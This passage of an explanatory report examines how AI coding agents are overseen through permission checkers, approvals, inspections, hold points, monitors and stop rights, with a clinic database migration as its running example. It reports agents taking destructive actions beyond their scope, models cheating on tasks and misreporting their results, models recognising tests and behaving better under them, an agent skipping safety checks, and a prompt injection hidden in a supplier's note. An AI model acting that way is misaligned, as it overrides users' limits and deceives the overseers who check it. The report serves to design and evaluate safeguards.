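For the March 2026 version, Anthropic reported that the full system blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and missed 17 per cent of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. The second stage therefore removes most of the false alarms but also lets more of the overeager actions through.

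In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as approved by the user. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent prepared to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier treated agreement to the task as agreement to everything the agent might do to complete it. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

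A human approver can make this mistake too. If the clinic's manager asks the agent to "free up some space", a tired colleague may approve deleting last month's backups because the manager asked for space.

In the August study, the automated checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 per cent, and did equally well late in a session. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Adding the testers as a second layer after the checker would have reduced the missed commands only from 116 to 110. The testers caught 5 per cent of the commands the checker missed, compared with 13.6 per cent of all the commands, so the two layers were not quite independent, just as two models tend to make the same errors.

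Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Another model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In tests by Apollo Research, an outside company, the checker missed 12 per cent of artificial attacks, which fell to 7 per cent after Anthropic gave it more context about what it was protecting.

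By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. The clinic's migration is such a change.

### Seventeen per cent missed, or eighty-one

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of software maintenance: cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting leftover files and deleting old branches (parallel versions of a project's code). They made the purpose of each request clear but deliberately left its exact target, extent or risk vague. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went too far.

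Part of the gap arises because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without sending them to the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were such edits. When the usual command for deleting leftover files was unavailable, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state, and in that family of tasks auto mode missed 92.9 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it still missed 70.3 per cent of those it should have blocked, and it blocked 31.9 per cent of the legitimate ones.

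The rest of the gap comes mainly from how researchers chose the dangerous actions for each test. The planted commands in the August study were clearly dangerous. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so a person had already recognised each one as wrong. Ji and colleagues compared every action with an answer key that listed the permitted targets, whether or not the request made those limits clear. They do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's.

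Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of three products. Of the actions outside the permitted scope that reached the checkers, Claude Code's checker missed 54 per cent, Qwen Code's 80 per cent and Codex's 93 per cent. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say whose. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved.

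Of the 143 actions outside the scope, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything the agent's tools had returned. So Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and component, and resubmitted the same actions. The three checkers then missed between 8 and 26 per cent of the out-of-scope actions, and blocked fewer legitimate ones than before.

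| Test of Claude Code's checker | Actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overeager actions, March 2026 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, 1,053 planted commands, August 2026 | 11% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, including unchecked edits, April 2026 | 81% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, checked actions only | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests, November 2026 | 54% | 37% |
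| Yang and colleagues, same actions with the scope stated | 8% | 2% |

The last two rows are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions. Yang and colleagues submitted those 24 to the same checker three times with the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. A single verdict on an ambiguous request therefore depends partly on chance.

A checker can reasonably be blamed for missing an unwritten rule, because Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the user has not authorised as forbidden. A cautious approver who did not know whose files they were would ask. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include an agent that guesses which job the user meant by "cancel my job", and one that deletes shared branches when asked to "clean up old branches". These closely resemble two of the four families in the test.

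More capable models did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced the checkers' models with stronger ones, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a reasoned verdict on any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, it also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

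This fits the argument in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) that people remain necessary because some decisions depend on facts that only the user has. Wang, Li and Tian reviewed 21 deployed agent systems in April 2026 and found that 15 asked users to approve actions while the agent worked. Anthropic has since made automated approval the default, so the industry is less united than it was. The argument still applies when rules are missing, but it supports asking users what the limits are more strongly than asking them about every command, because a person who clicks "approve" without reading is not using what only they know.

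However, stating the limits is not quite enough. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

The firm's risk calculation therefore needs several failure probabilities for one checker. About 0.1 may be reasonable for an obviously destructive command. For an action that breaks an unwritten limit, the tests suggest a probability somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8 for Claude Code, which makes the checker a very weak layer against such actions.

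### Showing the approver more

Some bad approvals happen because the request does not contain the evidence needed to refuse it. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent later asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request seems fine to an approver who does not know how the agent made the file.

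Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind, who made 960 decisions in all. With an ordinary short description, people approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe actions. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3 per cent, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5 per cent. Also spelling out the combined consequence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") reduced it to 24.2 per cent, though this last drop could be due to chance. Fuller information clearly helped, but the median decision time rose from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the consequence spelled out. People are unlikely to spend that long on each of several hundred requests.

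The text of a command may also hide what it does. Programmers often run a command called "make clean" to delete temporary files, but a separate file in the project determines what it deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called Caper that tries each command in a sandbox first. Caper saves a copy of the environment, runs the command without internet access and gives a model a short report of what happened. The model then keeps the result or restores the copy. Over 682 tasks, 6.7 per cent ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8 per cent with six other systems. On tasks where a harmless-looking tool destroyed files, the figures were 7.8 and at least 35.3 per cent.

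Caper can rehearse only what happens inside its sandbox. It could show the clinic that a clean-up command would delete files the booking software needs, if the sandbox contained those files, but it could not take back an email sent to patients.

### Plans, steps or only what cannot be undone

The clinic's manager could approve the agent's plan on Friday, every step over the weekend, or just the few steps that nobody could reverse.

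A plan is short, and users reject plans often enough to suggest that they think about them. The manager can see that the agent intends to connect the booking software before anyone has compared the records, and change the order. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details. "Copy the appointments" looks the same whether or not the agent will confuse days and months. The agent may also depart from the plan. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, half the developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for, and these developers were more likely to want the agent to check with them before departing from the plan.

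Approving each step would show the manager the exact command, but it would require perhaps hundreds of requests. The manager could still miss harm that builds up over several steps, as with the invoices. Refusing a step may not achieve much either. Salerno and colleagues recommend that systems distinguish refusing one action from ruling out an approach, because an agent told not to delete a folder may look for another way to free the space. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only mean that the person was tired.

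If the system asks only about irreversible actions, the manager might get two or three requests all weekend and have several minutes to spend on each. The system has to ask before the agent acts, because the manager can't stop the agent from wiping a server it has already wiped. It also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Copying patients' records to a temporary folder is easy to reverse, unless someone outside can read the folder. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker could always get a large payment through by splitting it into small ones that needed no approval, until the designers added a limit on the total.

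Some products combine these approaches. The *Singapore Consensus* describes OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. People may also prefer to confirm at points during a task rather than only at the end. Salerno and colleagues report this preference among the 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025).

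A sensible arrangement for the clinic would have the manager approve the plan and a written scope on Friday. An automated checker would then judge each step against that scope. The system would call the manager before switching over the booking software, before granting any new access, and whenever the checker could not determine whether the scope covered an action. Each call would include the command and its consequence.

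Nobody has tested this whole arrangement, but there is good evidence for writing down the scope. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks on all three products with the limits stated in the request, the agents proposed no out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs, so the checkers had nothing to catch. Those limits came from the answer key and were complete, whereas the clinic's manager can write down only the limits that somebody thinks of before the work starts.

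## Inspections: checking before the work is covered up

An inspector looks at what the worker has done, while an approver judges an action before the agent takes it, using a description and whatever limits somebody thought to write down. Inspection therefore helps with novel actions, because an inspector can see that a wall leans even if nobody foresaw the builder's mistake. But the inspector has to arrive while the work is still visible and recognise the fault.

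### Work left open

Most American cities and states use the International Building Code, a model code that they adopt with their own changes. Its inspections follow the order of construction. UNMC's *List of General Building Code Inspections*, a checklist from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, starts with the site and the foundations, then covers the pipes and reinforcement that will lie under the concrete slab, and then the frame of the building. Each inspection comes just before the next stage would hide the work.

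The permit holder must tell the building official when a stage is ready for inspection and keep the work visible and within reach. In one city's version of the code, published on eCode360, nobody may build past that stage until the official approves it, or cover faulty work until the official allows it. Approval does not excuse a violation that the inspector missed. If a builder covers something too early, an official can have it uncovered. Under *Concealed work*, a fire safety rule in Snohomish County, Washington, the county will not pay for this.

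American nuclear plants follow federal quality rules known as Appendix B, available online in the eCFR. Criterion X, which covers inspection, bars people from inspecting their own work. If inspectors cannot usefully examine the finished product, the company must monitor the methods, equipment and workers instead. If neither inspection nor monitoring is enough alone, it must do both. The company can also set hold points, where work must stop until its representative has inspected or watched a step and agreed that work can continue. The work documents must show these hold points.

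Industry also uses a weaker version, the witness point. The contractor tells the inspector when a step will happen, but may go ahead if the inspector does not come.

Other parts of Appendix B help make inspections reliable. Quality staff must have enough independence from cost and schedule pressure to raise problems. The company must calibrate its measuring instruments and label each piece of equipment with the inspections it has passed, so that nobody skips one by accident. People with no direct responsibility for an area must audit it periodically. The managers of Piper Alpha would have benefited from such audits.

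### The same stages in software

Lee argues that organisations can let agents propose work, then review it themselves before using it. This argument relies on inspections that software companies already carry out, which correspond fairly well to the stages on a building site.

| On a building site | For an agent | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|
| Officials examine the drawings | Someone reviews the agent's plan | Departures from the plan |
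| Engineers test materials and systems | Automated tests run after every change | Faults that nobody wrote a test for |
| An inspector examines exposed work | A developer reads the new code before it goes into use | Actions that left no trace in the code |
| The owner tries out part of the building | A few users get the new version first | Rare faults, and lasting harm to those few users |
| The contractor keeps site records | The harness logs every command and its result | Anything the log does not record |

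Software can hide work as thoroughly as concrete does. An agent may delete its temporary files when it finishes, overwrite the old version of a record, or combine 400 small edits into one change that nobody can follow. This tidying destroys evidence, although it is normally a good habit. The harness can keep the intermediate files and the log where the agent cannot change them, and delete them only after the inspection.

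The rule against inspecting one's own work is easy to break with agents, since the same agent can write a program, write its tests and report that they passed. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

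A convincing report can also mislead an inspector who has the evidence available. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice describes skimming sessions in which an automated grader had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The grader was right. The model's description of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. But going by the model's account, the grader seemed to have a bug.

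### Hold points for the migration job

The clinic's job needs only a few hold points, each just before a step that would hide a fault or make it harder to reverse.

| Work stops before | What someone checks | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts copying | The plan makes sense, and staff have restored the backup on a spare machine | The manager |
| The agent connects the booking software to the new database | Every record matches, and next week's appointments look right to a receptionist | The technician |
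| All staff start using the new system | One receptionist can find, book and cancel an invented appointment | The manager |
| Anyone deletes the old database | The clinic has worked normally for a week, and the backup still restores | The manager |

Deleting the old database is like pouring the concrete, because afterwards anyone who doubts an appointment can no longer look up the original and has only the backup to check. The clinic therefore needs a verified copy and a working backup before it allows the deletion.

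The harness has to enforce these stops, so the technician should issue the password for the connection setting only after the comparison.

The comparison program should come from someone other than the agent and have read-only access to both databases. It also needs calibrating, which the technician can do by changing one appointment in a spare copy and seeing whether the program finds the difference.

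Witness points suit the less important steps. The harness could message the technician whenever the agent finishes a table, and let the agent continue if nobody checks it. A hold point causes more delay, because an agent that finishes copying at three on Sunday morning has to wait until somebody is awake to check the work.

### How many changes to check

The clinic can compare all its records because a program does the comparing. A company whose agents make thousands of code changes a month may not have enough people to read them all, so it might inspect a random sample. If a share *p* of the changes is harmful and an inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one harmful change is

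1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of changes are harmful, checking 100 changes gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful change, and checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance. A company that checks 300 changes and finds no harmful ones can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of its changes are harmful.

That does not make the remaining changes safe. Among 10,000 changes, a rate of 1 per cent means 100 harmful ones, and a sample of 300 would contain about three of them. If the only harmful change in the 10,000 wipes a database, the sample has a 3 per cent chance of including it. Sampling works well for estimating the quality of routine work but will probably miss a rare disaster, so every irreversible step needs a hold point.

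The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every harmful change. If the inspector notices only a share *q* of them, *p* becomes *p* × *q*. In Anthropic's August study, testers refused 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. Approving commands is a different task from inspecting finished work, but an inspector with the same success rate would reduce *p* to about a seventh of its value.

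| Harmful changes the inspector recognises | Chance of finding one in 100 checks | Chance of finding one in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 95% |
| Half | 39% | 78% |
| 13.6% | 13% | 34% |

Suppose the clinic's agent swaps the day and month, as in the earlier example, wherever the result is still a valid date. This changes about 36 per cent of the dates in a year, so a random sample of ten appointments would almost certainly include a wrong date. But an inspector who reads only the new database will find nothing wrong, however large the sample, because the wrong dates look as plausible as the right ones.

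The other assumption is that faults are no more common outside the sample than in it. An inspector who picks short changes because they are quick to read may never see the long, confusing ones where mistakes are more likely. Random sampling can also miss faults that affect only unusual cases. If the copy goes wrong for five of 20,000 patients because their names contain a rare character, a random sample of 300 has about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Someone who knows the old system could do better by checking odd names, cancelled bookings and appointments on the day the clocks change.

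### What happens to reviewers with practice

Reviewers may also become less careful over months of similar work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in public records from January to July 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's changes. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes proposed by coding agents. It split each person's reviews at the midpoint in time and compared the earlier part with the later one.

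The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. (Reviewers can also request changes or comment without giving a verdict.) The rise was 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot, among 241 reviewers, and 3.8 points for another agent, Devin, though the rise for Devin could be due to chance. The study had too few reviewers of the other agents to tell whether their approval rates rose.

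Reviewers also seemed to look less closely as they gained experience. Across all the agents, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22 per cent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their experience to 0.79 in the last tenth. The comments also became shorter. People whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate hardly changed did not cut back. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, though this probably reflects a longer queue and not slower reading.

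Another possible explanation is that the agents got better. All four main agents received updates during those months, and better code needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues found that the changes had not become smaller, and that reviewers' approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. This makes a general drift towards leniency less likely, but we would also expect it if the agents had improved.

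A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts somewhat against improvement as the cause. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study did not measure code quality and is not presented as proof of the cause. The reviewers worked on fairly popular public projects, and companies may review more strictly.

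Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look after long runs of approvals. Companies could also copy airport security, where the X-ray machine sometimes adds the image of a weapon to a harmless bag and records whether the screener notices. Planting a few faults would let a company measure how often its reviewers miss them, as long as somebody removed the faults before release.

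### When the inspected party recognises the inspection

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed official emissions tests because their software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, so the software could recognise a test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned.

Researchers discovered the problem by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. They had expected fairly clean exhaust, but measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the American limit. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve the next year's models until Volkswagen explained the results. The approval worked as a hold point, but only after researchers had collected evidence outside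 the laboratory.

AI models can also often tell a test from real use, although nobody programs them to. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked which were which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest in its family. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

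Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it would consider the question during a job or behave differently if it did. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues which found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

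Fable 5.2 may be an exception to Knecht's finding. In a task designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut, peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

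Inspectors cannot count on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites government tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. In the worst case, an agent would behave perfectly whenever it recognised a check. If it recognised four in five checks and did harm in 1 per cent of the rest, 300 checks would have a 45 per cent chance of catching it, compared with 95 per cent if it recognised none.

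A model can also mistake real work for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the July incident in which Mythos 5 targeted a real open-source project. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

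### Checks that are harder to recognise

One answer is to inspect without warning. American nuclear plants must give inspectors from the NRC, the federal regulator, immediate access, and staff may not tell others on site that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. But an AI model can recognise a test from its contents. It may notice, for example, that a clinic with three patients and a suspiciously convenient password is invented.

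Checks on real work avoid much of this problem. Since 2017, European regulators have required road tests of new car models as well as laboratory tests. For agents, the simplest version is to record the work in a log that the agent cannot edit, and to choose what to inspect only after the work is finished. The agent cannot behave better only on the inspected parts, because nobody has chosen them while it is working. It may still behave better throughout if it expects an inspection, which would be a good result as long as the inspections continue.

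This approach finds harm only after it has happened, so developers also want realistic tests before release. OpenAI researchers have proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the new model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this did not remove every clue that the conversation was a test. Conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use than others did, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.

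The clinic can often check the agent's work without having to know what the agent believes. Staff can see whether the appointments match even if the agent suspected a test. This works well for data, which stays the same when somebody examines it. But a program is a product that can behave differently under inspection, as Volkswagen's cars did when regulators tested them. Agents can also write programs that do unusually well on a known test. Fable 5.2 tailored its program to the test data when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. If the clinic's agent writes a script to synchronise appointments every night, staff should run it on records the agent has never seen.

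Some harm does not show in the finished product. If the agent had left a copy of the new database where outsiders could read it, the database itself would look the same. To detect this, the clinic would have to watch the agent do the job, following Criterion X's instruction for work that nobody can inspect afterwards.

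## Monitoring, stopping and undoing

Unlike an inspector who arrives afterwards, someone who watches the work can interrupt it before the harm is complete. Welders have long had such a watcher, because a spark can fall through a crack in the floor and start a fire where the welder can't see it. The American workplace rules in eCFR's *General requirements* require a fire watch wherever welding could start more than a minor fire, for example where combustible material is within 35 feet. The watcher keeps an extinguisher ready, fights a fire only if it is obviously small enough for the equipment, and otherwise raises the alarm.

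The watch continues after the welder has finished, since embers can smoulder. The federal rule requires at least half an hour. The National Fire Protection Association's standard required the same until its 2019 edition raised the minimum to an hour, according to the American standards institute, ANSI. UCF's *Hot Work* (2025), a safety sheet from the University of Central Florida, adds that the person authorising the permit can require longer. One reason to do so is that retained heat has helped to rekindle fires up to four hours after the work, according to insurance data cited by a former engineer at the association in *Still Hot* (Verzoni, 2021).

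An agent's work can also cause problems after it appears to be finished. If the clinic's agent writes a script to synchronise appointments every night, the script may first run after the agent has reported success and its accounts have expired. The clinic should keep monitoring until at least after the first nightly run and the first busy morning.

### The right to stop a job

Under rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), everyone on an American offshore oil or gas platform has the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge must make sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way. Only the person with ultimate authority over the platform may restart the work, after deciding that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded.

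At the clinic, a receptionist who notices wrong appointments on Sunday should be able to stop the agent without first convincing the technician. For the stop to be orderly, the technician should write down beforehand how to leave things safe at each stage. If the agent stops during the copying, the old system still works, but if it stops after disconnecting the booking software from the old database and before connecting it to the new one, the clinic has no working system.

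The stop should also disable the agent's accounts. A typed request to stop works only if the model obeys it, and closing the agent's window may not end programs it started.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a larger-scale stop of this kind. The company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. It restored limited access only after it had built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, begun monitoring whole runs and given users more control.

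The right to stop is useful only if somebody realises something is wrong. McLeod (2016), in *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies*, describes a crew preparing to send an inspection device through a pipeline. They pumped in nitrogen, not knowing a valve was closed. The pressure rose so far above the gauge's range that the needle swung round to zero. The crew concluded that no gas was flowing and asked for more, and the equipment burst within two minutes. Their employer could reasonably have expected them to stop if they were in doubt, but McLeod points out that they had no doubt.

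An instruction to stop when unsure has the same weakness. Microsoft's agent, for instance, went ahead with a shutdown after only three of its five safety checks because the situation resembled an earlier safe one. The clinic should choose stopping conditions that a separate program can measure, such as a difference in the number of records or a nearly full disk.

### An alarm has to be faster than the harm

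An alarm counts as a layer of protection only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time until the harm is final

In 2005, a fuel depot at Buncefield in England exploded after a petrol tank overflowed. Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group later published guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), that divides an operator's response into observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning what to do and acting. The operator must finish all four before the process passes the "point of no return". Any estimate of how long the steps take should allow for a newcomer, or for an experienced operator who has never met that alarm.

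The guidance sets the alarm levels by working backwards from these times. In one example, a tank 20 metres high fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. An automatic shut-off, with a back-up valve in the control room, needs two minutes to stop the flow. The level can rise 8 centimetres in that time, so the shut-off is set at 19.92 metres. An operator answering the ordinary alarm needs five minutes, in which the level can rise another 20 centimetres, so that alarm is set at 19.72 metres. Real tanks may need further allowances for surges and for liquid that expands as it warms.

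Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, recommends a wider margin. The time allowed for the response should be at most half the time available, and it should be more than five minutes if the operator can deal with the problem from the control room, or more than ten if someone has to go out into the plant. A person is therefore a suitable safeguard only when the harm takes more than 10 minutes to develop in the first case, or more than 20 in the second.

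Bridges still thinks companies are too reluctant to rely on people, who can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. But operators may have no time to look up a procedure, so they need practice, perhaps one drill per person per alarm each year. The British guidance says analysts should normally assume a failure probability of at least 0.1 for an alarm that relies on an operator. The firm in the earlier example assumed that minimum for its monitor, so if the monitor works by alerting a person, the firm's figure leaves no margin for a slow response.

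Deleting a database leaves almost no time to stop it. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that stores programmers' code, meant to clear a database directory on a standby server but ran the command on the live one. The engineer noticed within a second or two and cancelled it, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained.

Suppose the clinic's monitor raises an alarm within a minute, and the on-call engineer takes 10 minutes to wake up and log in, 15 to understand the problem and 4 to fix it. The response takes 30 minutes in total, so by Bridges's margin the harm should take at least an hour to become final. The clinic can gain that time by slowing the deletion, since no engineer can respond in a second. The harness could hold every deletion for an hour before carrying it out. A better option is for the harness to hide and lock the database, so that it can still be recovered,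 and for a separate account to erase it a month later.

The delay must also be long enough for someone to notice the mistake. If the monitor raises no alarm and nobody will miss the records until Monday, an hour's delay on Saturday night achieves nothing. Even a week may be too short for a list that staff use only once a month.

### What a monitor can enforce

A program can make simple decisions much faster than an engineer. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a prototype that checks each action an agent proposes against written rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The prototype took an average of 0.2 milliseconds to decide. The action waits for the decision, so it cannot cause harm first, and the response-time rule is met automatically.

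AgentWall made the expected decision in 13 of 14 tests. In the other, a rule against deleting the whole disk was too broad, so AgentWall blocked the deletion of a temporary folder when it should have asked the user. Because the tests were few and covered known kinds of danger, they are better evidence that such a check is fast than that its rules cover everything.

Even a monitor with perfect rules has limits. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 what a monitor can enforce if it sees each step that a program is about to take and can halt the program, but cannot see its future steps. The answer is that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. "Safety" has an exact meaning here. Let Γ be the set of runs that a rule permits, and let σ be a run that breaks the rule. The rule is a safety property if there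 is always some step *i* such that

σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ for every possible continuation τ

where σ[..*i*] means the first *i* steps of σ. In other words, every violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing the program does later can repair it. The monitor can enforce the rule by halting the program just before that moment.

The monitor can use only the current run, because it cannot observe other runs the program might have made. It cannot allow a forbidden situation that a later step might correct, because the program might stop before that step. And it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it would never intervene. Any rule that a monitor can enforce within these limits is a safety property.

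A monitor cannot enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen, because until the end it still might. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

| Rule for the clinic's agent | Can a monitor enforce it by halting the agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
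| Never write to the old database | Yes | A single step breaks the rule |
| Make no outside connection after reading patients' records | Yes | The monitor can remember that the agent has read them |
| Reveal nothing about patients in a public report | Not exactly | The answer depends on what the report would have contained if the records had been different |
| Finish the copy eventually | No | An unfinished copy could still be finished later |
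| Never leave the booking software down for more than ten minutes | No | Halting the agent does not stop the clock |

For the public report, the clinic could enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no reports once the agent has read the records. This would be safe but would also block harmless reports. The ten-minute rule is formally a safety property, since it is broken at a definite moment. But Schneider points out that a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Halting the agent halfway through the switch would probably make the interruption longer.

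Schneider's result also assumes that the rule describes the forbidden action correctly. A rule against sending messages works only if it covers every way the program could send one, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the system. This matters more for an agent that chooses its own methods than for a program that always sends messages in the same way.

### Changing an action, or taking over

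Some monitors can hold back a program's actions and insert others, as well as halt the program. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker proved that these monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For instance, a monitor could hold back every step of a purchase until the program has completed both the payment and the delivery, and then release them together. If the program never finishes, none of the steps takes effect.

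The clinic's harness could handle the switch between databases the same way. It would record the agent's request to disconnect the old database, wait until the agent had supplied a working connection to the new one, and then make both changes. Recoverable deletion is another example, since the harness replaces the requested action with a milder one. However, the harness cannot delay a step for long if the agent needs its result to choose the next one.

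Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a design called Simplex, which has two controllers. A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, but nobody can fully verify it, so a simpler one that engineers can show is safe stands by to take over. Decision logic monitors the system's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

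The simple controller must take over before the aircraft reaches the safety limit, because a moving aircraft cannot recover instantly. Engineers have to show that, from any point within the takeover boundary, the simple controller can bring the system back without crossing the limit. For a physical machine, they can often use its equations of motion to calculate the region from which recovery is possible. If they set the boundary too close to the limit, the simple controller may take over correctly but be unable to recover in time.

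Sha also applied the idea to software, using the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program runs first. It can only swap items, so it cannot lose or alter any. If the result is out of order, or the program takes too long, a slower program that engineers have verified sorts the list instead.

This design suits an agent better than a list of forbidden actions, because nobody has to predict how the complex controller will go wrong. People only need to know where the boundary is and that recovery works from there. The clinic's simple controller could be a short script that reconnects the booking software to the old database whenever the new one stops responding. The technician has no mathematical proof that this will work, so she should rehearse it on Friday.

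Once a receptionist takes a booking on the new system, the old database is out of date, and by Monday afternoon switching back could lose dozens of appointments. Keeping the old server for a week is therefore not enough to make the move reversible. An ordinary program, not the agent, should also save each new booking or cancellation in a format that lets staff add it to the old database.

Simplex protects only against dangers that show up in its decision logic's measurements. A script that checks whether the database responds will not detect a leak of patients' records, and no controller could undo the leak even if it were detected.

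### Keeping the monitor out of reach

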